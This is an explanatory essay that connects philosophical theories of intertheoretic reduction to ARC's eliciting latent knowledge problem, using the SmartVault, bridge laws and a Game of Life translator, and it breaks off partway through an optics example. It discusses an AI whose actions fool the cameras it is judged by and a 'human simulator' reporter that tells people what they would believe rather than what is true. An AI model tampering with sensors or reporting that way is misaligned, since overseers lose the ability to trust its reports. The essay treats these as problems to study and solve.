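# Intertheoretic reduction as a guide to mapping human concepts onto an AI's variables

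## The question an AI reporter faces when its model of the world is not ours

Philosophers of science who study intertheoretic reduction compare two theories of the same part of the world, usually an older and a newer one, and ask how much of the older theory the newer one can recover. They identify terms of the old theory with terms of the new when the recovery goes well, and drop old terms that they conclude refer to nothing when it goes badly enough.

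A similar choice comes up with neural networks. A network trained to predict events develops internal quantities that nobody designed, and some of them may carry information about things people care about. Anyone who wants to question such a network has to decide which of those quantities, if any, corresponds to a phrase like "the diamond is in the vault". The best-known statement of this problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does mostly theoretical work on making AI systems act as people intend.

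### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and is packed with sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI does it. Its core is the predictor, a trained model that predicts what the camera will show next from the video so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure tries many action sequences on the predictor, and the system carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best.

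People want to keep the diamond, though, and they are rating the video. An action sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, can score as well as one that stops the thief. Adding cameras helps up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on it. This is partly because a capable enough system could get around the new cameras too, and partly because they dislike a world in which people keep installing sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

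If a predictor correctly predicts a normal-looking video after a sequence of actions that sabotages the camera, the sabotage must have entered into its computation somewhere. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the sabotage, and the knowledge is latent because the output doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of extracting that knowledge.

The reporter is a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train one is on situations so simple that people are sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would get a perfect score in training.

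To show this, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark which variables depend on which and probabilities give the strength of the dependence. The two nets have different variables. Real predictors will be messier, but Christiano and colleagues would not trust a training method on a messy case if it fails on this simple one.

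Let *z* be the values of the predictor's variables and *h* a variable in the human's net. The **direct translator** computes *h* = *f*(*z*), where *f* is a function that turns the predictor's description into the human's. Suppose *h* is the location of the diamond, with the possible values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. Then *f* searches the points for the diamond and returns the value of *h* that fits its coordinates.

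The **human simulator** ignores most of *z*. It uses only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part to work out what a person who saw them would conclude about *h*. The two reporters agree whenever a person can tell from the video what happened. When the sabotage is too good for a person to spot, the direct translator answers "no" to the question about the pedestal and the human simulator answers "yes".

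Training does not favour the translator here. The labels come from people looking at videos, and the human simulator, in a way, reproduces exactly the process that produces them. If a person labels a case wrongly, the simulator copies the mistake and is rewarded for it.

### The search for a correspondence

A natural next step is to improve the training data. A skilled person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of, and the operator builds a plan around number 9. An observer who happens to think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, and so will a reporter that imitates the observer. But a reporter that does the best possible reasoning with human concepts would check number 9 as well. It would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that exploits a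 fact about transistors that no human knows.

Christiano and colleagues then consider having AI assistants teach people more science to extend human concepts. They object that this could take far more computation than training the predictor did, and they want a method that adds only a little to the computation used in training. As a last resort, people could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. That model might contain no variable for "diamond", in which case people could forecast the video very well but would have no way to ask about anything else.

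That leaves people with two models of the world and no way to translate between them. Christiano and colleagues call the search for a correspondence **ontology identification**, where an "ontology" is the set of things and properties that a model works with. The mismatch might be orderly, as when the AI's model has atoms where ours has solid objects, or so messy that no human would recognise the parts of the AI's model.

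In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* records 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and sorts about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples to them. One family rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whether the diamond is safe or someone has hacked the camera to show the same video. But a bad reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers to pick some story that fits the video. Its answers then vary a great deal and have nothing to do with the diamond. Most of the other proposals also constrain the reporter's form, for instance by requiring it to read few of the predictor's variables, but they leave open what makes a correspondence the right one.

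The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved to a more concrete goal. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn towards understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. The part of the programme closest to the vault, a test of whether an output looks good for the right reasons, was "mostly on the back burner" in June 2026, according to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back in 2026 to run the centre, gives it roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

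Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this gap from the start. In a footnote, they say they cannot specify precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their informal picture is that both models predict well because each has some "real" correspondence to the world, so translation goes from the predictor's variables to the world and then to the human's variables. They add that understanding this relationship better philosophically is one possible approach to ELK, though perhaps not a necessary one. Philosophers of science have studied a closely related problem for decades.

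### Theories, reduction and elimination

A theory here is a set of general statements, scientific or not, that people use together to explain and predict things. For example, people who live with thunderstorms have a small theory of lightning. They believe that the flash comes before the thunder, that lightning tends to hit tall things and can set a tree on fire, and, in many places, that it never strikes twice in the same spot.

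One theory reduces to another when its statements, or statements close to them, follow from the other theory together with some links between the two vocabularies. Here the link is that lightning is an electrical discharge, and most of the lore about lightning then follows from physics. A discharge between cloud and ground tends to run through tall objects, it heats the air so fast that the air expands with a bang, and its light reaches an observer before its sound does. The saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice does not follow, because a tall mast attracts discharges for as long as it stands, and lightning hits some masts many times a year. People can reject that saying and still believe that lightning exists.

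Elimination is what happens to the ghost in the upstairs corridor. A family believes in it because the floorboards creak at night and one corner is always cold. A builder finds that the timber shrinks as the house cools and that the window frame has a gap in it. The creaks and the cold were real, and the builder's account explains both. But nothing in that account is a dead person, or walks, or causes the creaks and the cold together, and so the family stops talking about a ghost. (Medicine dropped miasma, the bad air that doctors once blamed for epidemics, in a broadly similar way.)

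Both examples depended on the statements around the word. The word "lightning" alone is neither true nor false, and nothing about lightning follows from physics until somebody adds what lightning is supposed to do. Likewise, before anyone can look for "the diamond is in the vault" in a predictor, they need to write down some of what people believe about diamonds in vaults: that a diamond stays where it is unless something moves it, that it is in one place at a time, that a working camera with a clear view will show it, and that a glass copy may look the same on camera without being the diamond.

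The predictor might contain two candidate quantities, one that records whether the diamond is on the pedestal and another that records whether the camera will show a diamond there. They normally have the same value, so a search for whatever correlates with the right answers could pick either. A richer theory rules out more wrong candidates. The belief about glass copies, for example, distinguishes these two, because after a glass copy replaces the diamond, the belief holds for the pedestal quantity and fails for the camera quantity.

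A richer theory also contains more mistakes. If the match had to preserve all of people's beliefs, one false saying about lightning would force us to conclude that lightning does not exist. Anyone who uses reduction on a predictor therefore has to decide how much error to tolerate, and in which situations.

### A proposal to solve the problem by reduction

In May 2026 a short proposal suggested attacking ELK this way, by brute force and with unlimited computing power if necessary. The first step is to write the human model of physics in formal terms, assuming that the model is true enough or that someone can check whether it is. The second is to prove that the predictor's model reduces to the human one under normal conditions. The proof would include the correspondence between the two models, and the reporter could use it to read off the answer about the diamond.

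The proposal's precedent is physics, where general relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics when speeds are low and gravity is weak. The proposal assumes that the predictor aims only to predict accurately, not to mislead anyone, and that something strongly correlated with the real diamond matters to the accuracy of its predictions. Its author argues that, under these assumptions, one can treat the predictor more or less as a theory of physics.

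The restriction to "normal conditions" is less damaging than it may look, even though the vault's owner worries about abnormal ones. A robber who swaps the diamond and hacks the camera does something unusual by human standards, but the diamond in the robber's pack still obeys ordinary mechanics. Even if an attack exploits unknown facts about transistors, people's theory of the diamond still holds when their theory of the camera fails.

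The author's boldest claim is that there ought to be one canonical way to match one model of physics to another, because if several equally good matches gave different pictures of reality, human physics would not be grounded in anything. That seems too quick. Suppose that the human theory treats left and right alike. Then a correspondence that swaps left and right throughout satisfies every law in the theory as well as the correct one does, but places the diamond on the wrong side of the room. This does not make human physics groundless. The laws alone do not fix the match, so somebody has to tie a few terms to things that people can observe. It is hard to say in advance how often this ambiguity would affect a question that matters.

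The author raises three worries about the second step. The predictor might mix high-level and low-level variables, with some describing single atoms and others whole rooms, so that its laws can't be stated at any one level. It might use several models of physics at once and switch between them, in which case we would learn little about the others from a proof about one. Or it might have no real laws, only heuristics that work in the situations it has met.

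The author is unsure how serious these problems are and hopes that a clever enough version of reduction would deal with them automatically. One reason to take them seriously is that Christiano and colleagues expect a realistic predictor to be messy, perhaps with simple heuristics or separate models for different situations.

The author has a partial reply on heuristics. If knowledge of the diamond requires that something correlated with the diamond contribute to the predictions, then a predictor that runs on rules of thumb does not know what the laws imply beyond the reach of those rules, and no reporter can be at fault for leaving it out. This is a fair point about the word "know", but it hardly helps the owner of the diamond. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers a similar possibility, that no efficient method could tell actions that keep people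 safe from actions that merely fool the sensors. The model would then, in a deep sense, not know that it is tampering, and even perfect labels would not produce a good reporter.

Even with a complete formal physics, someone would still have to define "diamond", "vault" and "tampering", because they are not terms of physics. It seems more practical to start from the concept itself and the few generalisations about it.

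### The procedure and its verdicts

Put in order, and applied to the diamond, the procedure that theories of reduction suggest runs as follows.

1. Write down the **reduced theory**, the generalisations that people hold about the diamond and the vault. The predictor's model of the world is the **reducing theory**.
2. Propose a **bridge law**, a statement that links "the diamond is in the vault" to a machine variable. A **machine variable** is any quantity that one can compute from the predictor's internal state, whether a single unit, a direction among many units or something more complicated.
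3. Derive from the predictor's model the laws that the machine variable obeys. These form the **image** of the human theory. Rewritten in human terms with the help of the bridge law, the image becomes the **corrected theory**.
4. Measure how far the corrected theory departs from what people believed, and compare the result with a **tolerance**, the largest mismatch that still counts as success for a stated set of situations and a stated length of time.
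5. Check that the link is genuine, so that the variable follows the diamond itself and not the video or what people would believe on seeing it.
6. Give a verdict on the concept.

The verdict is **retention** if the old concept refers to something real that the predictor's model describes in other terms, as with lightning. The reporter can then answer the owner's question as asked. The verdict is **revision** if the concept survives only in a changed form, and the owner needs to learn what has changed before relying on a "yes". Christiano and colleagues mention a borderline robbery that might call for revision, in which a thief replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. The verdict is **elimination** if nothing in the predictor's model corresponds to the concept, and then neither "yes" nor "no" would be an honest reply.

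## Linking a human concept to a machine variable with a bridge law

The first step, writing down what people believe about the diamond in the vault, might produce this list:

1. If the diamond is in the vault and nothing moves it, it is still in the vault a minute later.
2. The diamond blocks some of the light that falls on it, so a working camera records something different from an empty pedestal.
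3. A thief who takes the diamond out of the vault has to pass the door.
4. A scale under the pedestal shows the diamond's weight for as long as the diamond sits there.

The other words in these lines need links too. Deriving line 3 from a predictor's model requires first finding something in the model that corresponds to "thief" and "door". Line 1 needs links only for the diamond, the vault and some notion of moving things, so it is a better place to start.

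The list should also include more than one way to detect the concept, which is partly why line 4 is there. Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) describes a person who knows temperature only as the reading on a mercury thermometer. If someone mentions a substance that melts at 15,000 degrees, this person may call the statement meaningless, because such thermometers vaporise near anything much hotter than 350 °C. The statement makes sense once the person learns that temperature also affects electrical resistance and can generate currents, which gives physicists other ways to measure it. An owner who understood "the diamond is in the vault" only as "the camera shows a diamond" would be just as puzzled by a report that the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it.

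### Connectability and derivability

Nagel published an early version of his account of reduction in 1949 and developed it in the 1961 book. He treats reduction as a form of explanation in which scientists deduce the laws of one theory from another theory.

Nagel calls a reduction homogeneous when the two theories share a vocabulary, and he finds such reductions unproblematic. Galileo's laws of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics both use positions, times and accelerations, so reducing one to the other requires only a deduction (which strictly yields only an approximation to Galileo's law). In a heterogeneous reduction, the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks. For example, the mechanics of molecules lacks the term "temperature", which thermodynamics uses. The vault is also a heterogeneous case, since no variable in the predictor is labeled "diamond".

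Nagel sets two formal conditions for heterogeneous reductions, in which the reduced theory uses terms that the reducing theory lacks. **Connectability** requires a bridge law for each of these terms, an added assumption that links what the term stands for to something the reducing theory can describe. **Derivability** requires that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory and the bridge laws.

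Connectability is needed because a deduction cannot end in a statement about temperature if none of its premises mentions temperature. But it is easy to satisfy on its own. Linking "the diamond is in the vault" to the predictor's estimate of the humidity in the room would be enough. Derivability rules out this link, because line 1 fails when the humidity changes and nobody has touched the diamond.

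Christiano and colleagues give a toy example in which a direct translator might check whether the 38th and 187th variables in the predictor's net are equal. Written as a bridge law, this link becomes "the diamond is in the room if and only if variable 38 equals variable 187". To meet the derivability condition, someone would have to show from the predictor's own rules that the two values, once equal, stay equal until something happens that counts as moving the diamond.

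### The gas law, line by line

Nagel's main example is the law that relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The model is a box of volume *V* containing *N* molecules, each of mass *m*, which are tiny elastic balls that exert forces only when they hit each other or the walls. In Max Kistler's simplified calculation (*The Material Mind*, 2025), they all move at the same speed *v*, and at any moment a sixth of them are heading straight for a given wall.

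- In a short time *t*, a patch of wall with area *A* receives (1/6)(*N*/*V*)*Avt* hits, because only molecules within a distance *vt* can reach it in time.
- Each molecule bounces back at the speed at which it arrived, so its momentum changes by 2*mv*.
- Force is change of momentum per unit of time, which gives (1/3)(*N*/*V*)*Amv*².
- Pressure is force per unit of area, so *p* = (1/3)(*N*/*V*)*mv*².

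A molecule's kinetic energy is *e* = ½*mv*², and substituting it gives the first line below. (If the molecules have a realistic spread of speeds, the formula still holds with *e* as their mean kinetic energy.) The reduction then takes three lines:

| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *pV* = (2/3)*Ne* | mechanics, with assumptions about molecules |
| 2 | *e* = (3/2)*kT* | the bridge law |
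| 3 | *pV* = *NkT* | the ideal gas law, by putting line 2 into line 1 |

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which ComPADRE's *Reading the content in the ideal gas law* gives as 1.381 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Nagel writes line 1 as *pV* = 2*E*/3 and calls *E* the mean kinetic energy, but the formula is correct only if *E* is the total kinetic energy of the sample, *Ne*.

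At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, the bridge law gives a mean kinetic energy per molecule of 1.5 × 1.381 × 10⁻²³ × 300, or about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A mole of gas has 6.022 × 10²³ molecules, so their total kinetic energy is about 3,740 joules. The product *pV* must equal two thirds of this total, or about 2,490 joules. If the gas fills 25 litres, its pressure is about 100,000 pascals, which is close to atmospheric pressure.

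Pressure and volume mean the same thing in both theories, and Nagel arrives at the bridge law by comparing the two expressions for *pV*. Kuipers (1982) points out that the argument also works in reverse, since line 1 follows from line 3 and the bridge law. A successful derivation gives little support to a bridge law that was chosen to make the derivation work.

Better evidence comes from results that nobody used to choose the link. The same bridge law implies that warming a mole of helium by one kelvin at constant volume takes about 12.5 joules, which matches measurements. Likewise, someone who picks a machine variable because it satisfies line 1 of the diamond list should then test it on the thief and the scale.

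The bridge law also holds only under certain conditions. A tank of gas on a moving train has more kinetic energy than one on the platform, but it is no hotter, so *e* has to leave out the motion of the gas as a whole. The gas must also be in equilibrium, meaning that collisions have spread the energy out and the overall distribution of speeds has stopped changing. Kistler argues that physicists need statistical ideas as well as the concepts of mechanics to get from individual molecules to a stable temperature. Paul Needham goes further and argues that if a reducing theory must include all the conditions that the reduction needs, then the temperature of a gas does not reduce to mean molecular kinetic energy.

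For a reporter, it may not matter much whether those conditions belong to the reducing theory or to the bridge law. But someone has to write them down, because a reporter that applies a link outside its conditions will give a confident but unsupported answer.

### Meaning, convention or fact

*The Reduction of Theories*, a set of lecture slides by Eric Anderson, lays out Nagel's reasoning about three things a bridge law could be. It could be true because of what its words mean, but the law linking temperature to molecular energy isn't, because people can say that their milk is at 10 °C without knowing that molecules exist. It could be a convention that scientists adopt so that they can get a value for molecular energy from a thermometer. Or it could be a factual claim, which experimenters can check because they can find the molecular energy without measuring the temperature.

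Nagel thinks a bridge law can be either a convention or a factual claim, depending on how the theory is presented. He mainly argues that analysing the word "temperature" will never establish the link the law states. Redefining the word doesn't help either, because one would still have to show that temperature in the new sense corresponds to temperature in the old sense.

In the vault example, the reporter's bridge law has to be a factual claim that could turn out to be false, rather than a definition. If an engineer simply defined "the diamond is in the vault" to mean that some internal unit is above 0.7, the reporter would always be right, but the owner, who was asking about the diamond itself, would still not know where it is.

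### Correlation or identity

A factual link can be a correlation, in which two properties always occur together, or an identity, in which they are one property under two names. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar argued in 1967 that reduction needs more than correlation. For example, the Wiedemann–Franz law lets us calculate how well a metal conducts heat at a given temperature from how well it conducts electricity, and vice versa, but nobody concludes that the two are the same property. Robert Causey held that reducing a theory means discovering identities between properties.

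Kuipers notes that a correlation between two properties needs a further explanation, whereas an identity does not. If the properties are merely correlated, there must be some reason why, and when that reason no longer applies, one can occur without the other. For example, once someone hacks the camera, the predictor's camera variable no longer tracks whether the diamond is there.

Kistler warns against inferring an identity from an equation alone. The formula *e* = (3/2)*kT* relates two numbers, and it would be true whether temperature is molecular energy or merely varies with it.

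Temperature and molecular energy are both properties of the gas, but a predictor's variable is a number inside a computer and isn't identical to a diamond in a vault. Any identity would be between the state of the world that the variable represents and the state that the owner's words describe.

### One-way and two-way links

The toy bridge law about variables 38 and 187 is an "if and only if" statement, so it holds in both directions. A weaker bridge law might hold in only one direction, such as "if the predictor is in state *M*, then the diamond is in the vault".

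Kistler notes that Nagel did not require two-way links, and that a one-way link is enough to connect the vocabularies. It is not enough to derive the laws. To get line 1 of the diamond list from the predictor's model, the argument has to go as follows:

- The diamond is in the vault now, so the predictor is in state *M*.
- If the predictor is in state *M* and its model contains nothing that counts as moving the diamond, its state for a minute later is *M′*.
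- If its state for a minute later is *M′*, the diamond is in the vault a minute later.

A one-way link from the predictor to the diamond supplies the last step of the argument but not the first, because it allows the diamond to be in the vault while the predictor is in some other state. In *Marrying the merits of Nagelian reduction and functional reduction*, Esfeld, Sachse and Soom likewise conclude that one-way links are enough to explain why a property is present in a particular case, but not to reduce the theory.

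The direction of the link determines which answers a reporter can justify. If *M* guarantees that the diamond is in the vault, the reporter can say "yes" whenever it finds *M*, but it has no grounds for "no" when *M* is absent. If the diamond's presence guarantees *M* but not the reverse, the reporter can justify "no" when *M* is absent, but it can never justify "yes". An owner who can have only one of these links should probably prefer the first, because trusting a false "yes" could mean losing the diamond.

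### One temperature, several mechanisms

The bridge law for gases does not cover everything that has a temperature. In a solid, the atoms vibrate around fixed positions and store energy in the forces between them as well as in their motion. At low temperatures, quantum effects also stop energy from being proportional to temperature. The radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature but contains no molecules. Doubling its temperature in kelvins increases the energy in each litre of radiation sixteenfold, while doubling the temperature of a gas only doubles the mean kinetic energy of its molecules.

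In **multiple realization**, one property of the reduced theory corresponds to different properties of the reducing theory in different systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Sklar argued in 1993 that the multiple realization of temperature is a problem for Nagel's model.

Jerry Fodor made the general objection in 1974, mainly about psychology. Suppose that pain is one kind of brain state in people, another in octopuses and perhaps something else in undiscovered creatures. Then no single physical property is present in all and only the cases of pain. Fodor thought bridge laws had to hold in both directions, so he concluded that there could be none for pain.

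One reply is to join the alternatives with "or", so that a creature is in pain if and only if it has the human state, or the octopus state, and so on. Fodor's side objects that this list may be endless, and that a string of unrelated states does not belong in a law of nature. The first objection is weaker for a predictor, because a trained network running on a real computer has only finitely many internal states. The list could still be far too long for anyone to write down or check.

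Jaegwon Kim, building on work by David Lewis, answers by reducing the concept separately within each group. In the stock example, which Esfeld and colleagues describe as artificial, pain goes with activity in "c-fibres" in humans and in "b-fibres" in octopuses. Within each species, pain occurs if and only if the corresponding activity does, and the laws about pain can be derived for that species. Esfeld and colleagues object that this loses what the general concept of pain captured, and Kim concedes that it amounts to eliminating pain as a scientific concept. Esfeld and colleagues instead propose dividing the concept more finely in the old theory's terms, so that each subtype matches one physical type.

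Biologists seem untroubled by this kind of variety. Kistler gives the example of the signals that direct a newly made protein to its place in the cell. The amino-acid sequences of these signals vary greatly in length and chemistry, yet each time biologists work out how one of them functions, they explain something about protein transport. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, hold that the supposed difficulties for Nagel's account either disappear on closer inspection or are substantive questions rather than refutations.

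Temperature also suggests what makes a set of local links more than an arbitrary list. If a gas, a piece of metal and the radiation around them are all at 500 K, no net heat flows between them. The formula relating energy to temperature differs for each, but the formulas must all give the same temperature when the systems are in thermal equilibrium.

A reporter can use a similar test. Suppose a predictor tracks the diamond with variable *a* while the lights are on and with variable *b* while they are off. The reporter needs two local bridge laws and a way to tell from the predictor's state which one applies. Unless something moves the diamond at the moment the lights go out, the value of *a* just before and the value of *b* just after should translate to the same answer about the diamond, because line 1 of the list doesn't mention lights. If the answers differ, at least one of the laws is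 wrong.

Allowing too many contexts is risky, because someone who is free to choose a new variable for each of a hundred situations can match almost any set of labels by luck. It would be safer to fix the contexts before looking at the labels, and to require each local link to recover the same generalisations about the diamond. If no link covers a situation, the reporter should answer "I don't know".

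### A complete translator for the Game of Life

Nobody has written out a full bridge law for a diamond, but Christiano and colleagues give one for a much simpler world, John Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

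In their example, the predictor has learned these rules. It considers possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that conflict with what the sensors have recorded, and assigns probabilities to the rest. The people in this world know nothing about cells. They see only counts of live cells over large areas, and explain them with a theory of objects, part of which looks like this:

| Object | Size | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
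|---|---|---|---|
| Active | varies | grows and shrinks randomly | two objects collide |
| A | 4 | stays still | Active turns into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | moves back and forth | Active turns into it on 3% of steps |
| D | 5 | moves diagonally | Active emits one on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | moves straight along the grid | Active emits one on 0.1% of steps |

Players of the game call D a glider. Under the bridge law for D, there is a D at a given place and time if and only if the cells there form a glider. In one arrangement, a glider's live cells are at (2,1), (3,2), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3), counting columns from the left and rows from the top.

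With this link, the human law about D follows from the rules for cells. At the first step, (2,1) and (1,3) have one live neighbour each and die, while the dead cells (1,2) and (2,4) have three each and come alive. Three more steps produce the original shape again, one column to the right and one row down. So a D at (4,10) at time 30, heading down and to the right with nothing in its way, should be at (5,11) at time 34, which is the answer people give in the example.

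The glider takes four forms as it moves and can travel in four directions, so a complete bridge law for D joins sixteen patterns with "or". This is multiple realization on a small scale. It is harmless because the list is short and the rules of the game, which turn each pattern into the next, explain why the patterns belong together.

The direct translator can now answer a question such as "What is the probability that there is a D at this place at this time?" It looks up the patterns for D and adds up the probabilities that the predictor assigns to histories in which one of those patterns is there. The human simulator works out which counts each history would produce and what a person would conclude from them. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.6 to histories with a glider and 0.4 to histories without one, and all of them produce the same counts. The translator answers 0.6,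 but if a person who saw those counts would be 95% sure of a glider, the simulator answers 0.95.

### Why the translation can cost more than the human

In this example people can write down the correct translation, but training might still not find it. A common way to steer training is to penalise complicated models. One might expect this to favour the translator, which only has to store how each human concept appears in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to store the whole human theory and a way to reason with it.

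The translator does look simple for gliders, since each pattern has only five live cells. But the Game of Life also allows enormous moving objects. To recognise one with a million cells, the translator may have to store the position of every cell, so the length of the translation grows in proportion to the object's size. The human theory grows much more slowly, because people still need to know little more than the object's size, which way it moves and what happens when it hits something. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator can be the simpler program, in which case a penalty on complexity favours the wrong reporter.

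The argument shows only that this can happen. There are exceptions, such as a large object with a repetitive structure, which has a much shorter description than a list of its cells. But Christiano and colleagues expect the problem to arise outside the Game of Life too. The human theory stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translation may have to pass through more and more layers, such as from fields to atoms to molecules to solid bodies. Training a reporter on a single question makes the translator smaller, but its size still has no obvious upper limit.

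Christiano and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about penalising the time a reporter takes. Matching a million cells is slow, but a translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out, while a simulator has to reason from the observations again each time. The penalty would favour the translator if the training questions were hard enough for this saving to outweigh the slow matching. They leave open whether anyone can build a dataset of such questions.

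So one can't choose between bridge laws by picking the shortest. The bridge law for temperature in a gas fits on one line and the one for a million-cell object might fill a book, but both can be correct.

### Finding the pattern by what it does

People may not have to write the translation themselves. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes scientists who have two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A about 0.0001% of the time, but the scientists see this happen a hundred times as often. They suppose some object travels from A to B and call it a glider, without knowing what it consists of.

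The scientists then train a model to predict the sensors and look for why the model reproduces the correlation. The explanation would involve five particular cells, and the scientists could apply it to a new case by checking whether those cells really appeared and nothing blocked them. This resembles what Kim and Lewis call functional reduction, in which one defines a property by its characteristic causes and effects and then looks for whatever plays that role at the lower level. The Alignment Research Center proposes to treat a strawberry the same way, as the usual common cause of a certain shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour.

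Other things can also set off both sensors, including a machine built to convince the scientists that a glider is there. The scientists could require gliders to account for, say, 99.9% of the sensors' correlation in the training data. If the explanation still meets this threshold without a rarer cause, they treat a new case that depends on that cause as possibly not a glider.

The same method can reject real gliders. In the training data, gliders form by chance when the grid starts, and that becomes part of the explanation. A "gun" is a pattern that emits one glider after another. Its gliders have a different origin, so the method flags them as anomalies. The post suggests looking for the latest common cause of the two signals, which would pick out the glider in flight and ignore how it formed. The Alignment Research Center was not sure that this would work. The vault's owner would face the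 same problem if the SmartVault protected the diamond in a way that never occurred in training. The diamond would be safe, but the reporter might be unable to report it.

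## Deriving a corrected version of the human theory

Once we have a bridge law, the next step is to derive people's beliefs about the diamond from the predictor's model. Nagel's derivability condition requires deriving those beliefs exactly as people hold them. But line 1 of the diamond list, that a diamond in the vault stays there unless something moves it, is not quite true. Diamond is carbon, and it burns in air at several hundred degrees Celsius, so a hot enough fire could destroy it on its pedestal. If the predictor's model gets the chemistry right, line 1 won't follow from it, because true premises never imply a false conclusion.

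The philosopher Paul Feyerabend made this objection to Nagel in 1962, using a reduction that Nagel had considered easy.

### Free fall

According to Galileo's law, a body falling near the ground accelerates at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, so the acceleration grows slightly as the body comes down. If *g*₀ is the acceleration at the surface and *R* is the Earth's radius, the acceleration at height *h* is

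*g*(*h*) = *g*₀ × (*R* / (*R* + *h*))²

With *R* = 6,371 km, *g*₀ = 9.82 m/s², no air, and no rotation of the Earth, the two theories compare as follows.

| Starting height | Gravity at that height | Error of assuming 9.82 m/s² | Time to fall, by Galileo's law | Extra time, by Newton's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 9.8197 m/s² | 0.003% | 4.5 s | 0.00006 s |
| 10 km | 9.789 m/s² | 0.3% | 45 s | 0.06 s |
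| 400 km | 8.69 m/s² | 13% | 285 s | 15 s |

Newton's theory implies a law of falling bodies that differs from Galileo's. Nobody in Galileo's time could have measured the difference for a fall from a tower, but Feyerabend (1962), in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism*, points out that the two laws contradict each other at any height above zero. Deriving Galileo's law exactly would require the false premise that gravity is the same at every height.

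Feyerabend expects this to happen often. Theories go beyond the observations that support them, and every measurement has a margin of error, so two theories can fit the same data and still be inconsistent with each other. A predictor's model and people's beliefs could likewise agree on every video anyone has checked but contradict each other about the next one.

Nagel replied in 1970 that the auxiliary assumptions of a reduction can include approximations. Feyerabend had already objected to this kind of answer, calling explanation "by approximation" partly subjective and too vague to count as an alternative account. His objection has some force, because someone has to choose how much error to tolerate. An error of 13% might not matter to a schoolchild estimating how long a rock takes to fall from 400 km, but it would ruin the plan for a satellite's orbit.

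The new theory can also change what the old evidence is evidence of. People once thought that Galileo's thermoscope, a forerunner of the thermometer, measured a property of the heated body alone. Physicists later learned that its reading also depended on atmospheric pressure and the shape of the instrument. People's labels for the vault videos may need to be reinterpreted in the same way. If the predictor's model includes a hacked camera, a "diamond present" label is evidence about what the camera showed, but may no longer be evidence about the diamond.

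### Schaffner's conditions

One way to avoid Feyerabend's problem is not to derive one theory from the other at all. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1956 that a new theory reduces an old one if it explains all the observations that the old one explained, and does so more systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this criterion too weak because, without a link between the theories, the new one's success gives no reason to keep using the old one. The criterion would also be too weak for the vault, because a predictor that forecasts the video better than people do would meet it, and its owner would still not know which part of the predictor concerns the diamond.

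In *Approaches to Reduction* (1967), Kenneth Schaffner proposed a general scheme that keeps the derivation but has the reducing theory yield a corrected version of the old theory. Free fall illustrates the scheme's five conditions.

1. Every basic term of the corrected theory either appears in the reducing theory or has a bridge law that connects it to terms there. Height, time and acceleration appear in both Galileo's law and Newton's theory, so free fall needs no bridge law.
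2. The corrected theory follows from the reducing theory and the bridge laws. For free fall, the corrected theory is the formula for *g*(*h*).
3. The corrected theory predicts more accurately than the old theory in almost all cases. It also shows why the old theory was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. Galileo's law leaves out the distance to the Earth's centre, and it works because any tower is tiny compared with 6,371 km.
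4. The reducing theory explains the old theory, in the sense that it implies the corrected version. (This adds little to the second condition.)
5. The old and corrected theories are strongly analogous, meaning that they are closely similar or give numerical predictions that are very close.

The third condition is the most useful for the vault. Suppose the predictor's model implies that a diamond stays in the vault unless something moves or burns it. This corrected belief gives better predictions than line 1, which left out temperature. It also explains why line 1 usually worked, because vaults rarely get hot enough to burn a diamond. A derivation that reproduced all of people's beliefs, mistakes included, would fail because it would predict no better than people already do.

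Schaffner's own main example comes from optics. Augustin-Jean Fresnel had found laws for how much light a surface such as glass reflects. For light that vibrates at right angles to the plane of the incoming and reflected rays, the reflected amplitude divided by the incoming amplitude is

sin(*r* − *i*) / sin(*r* + *i*)

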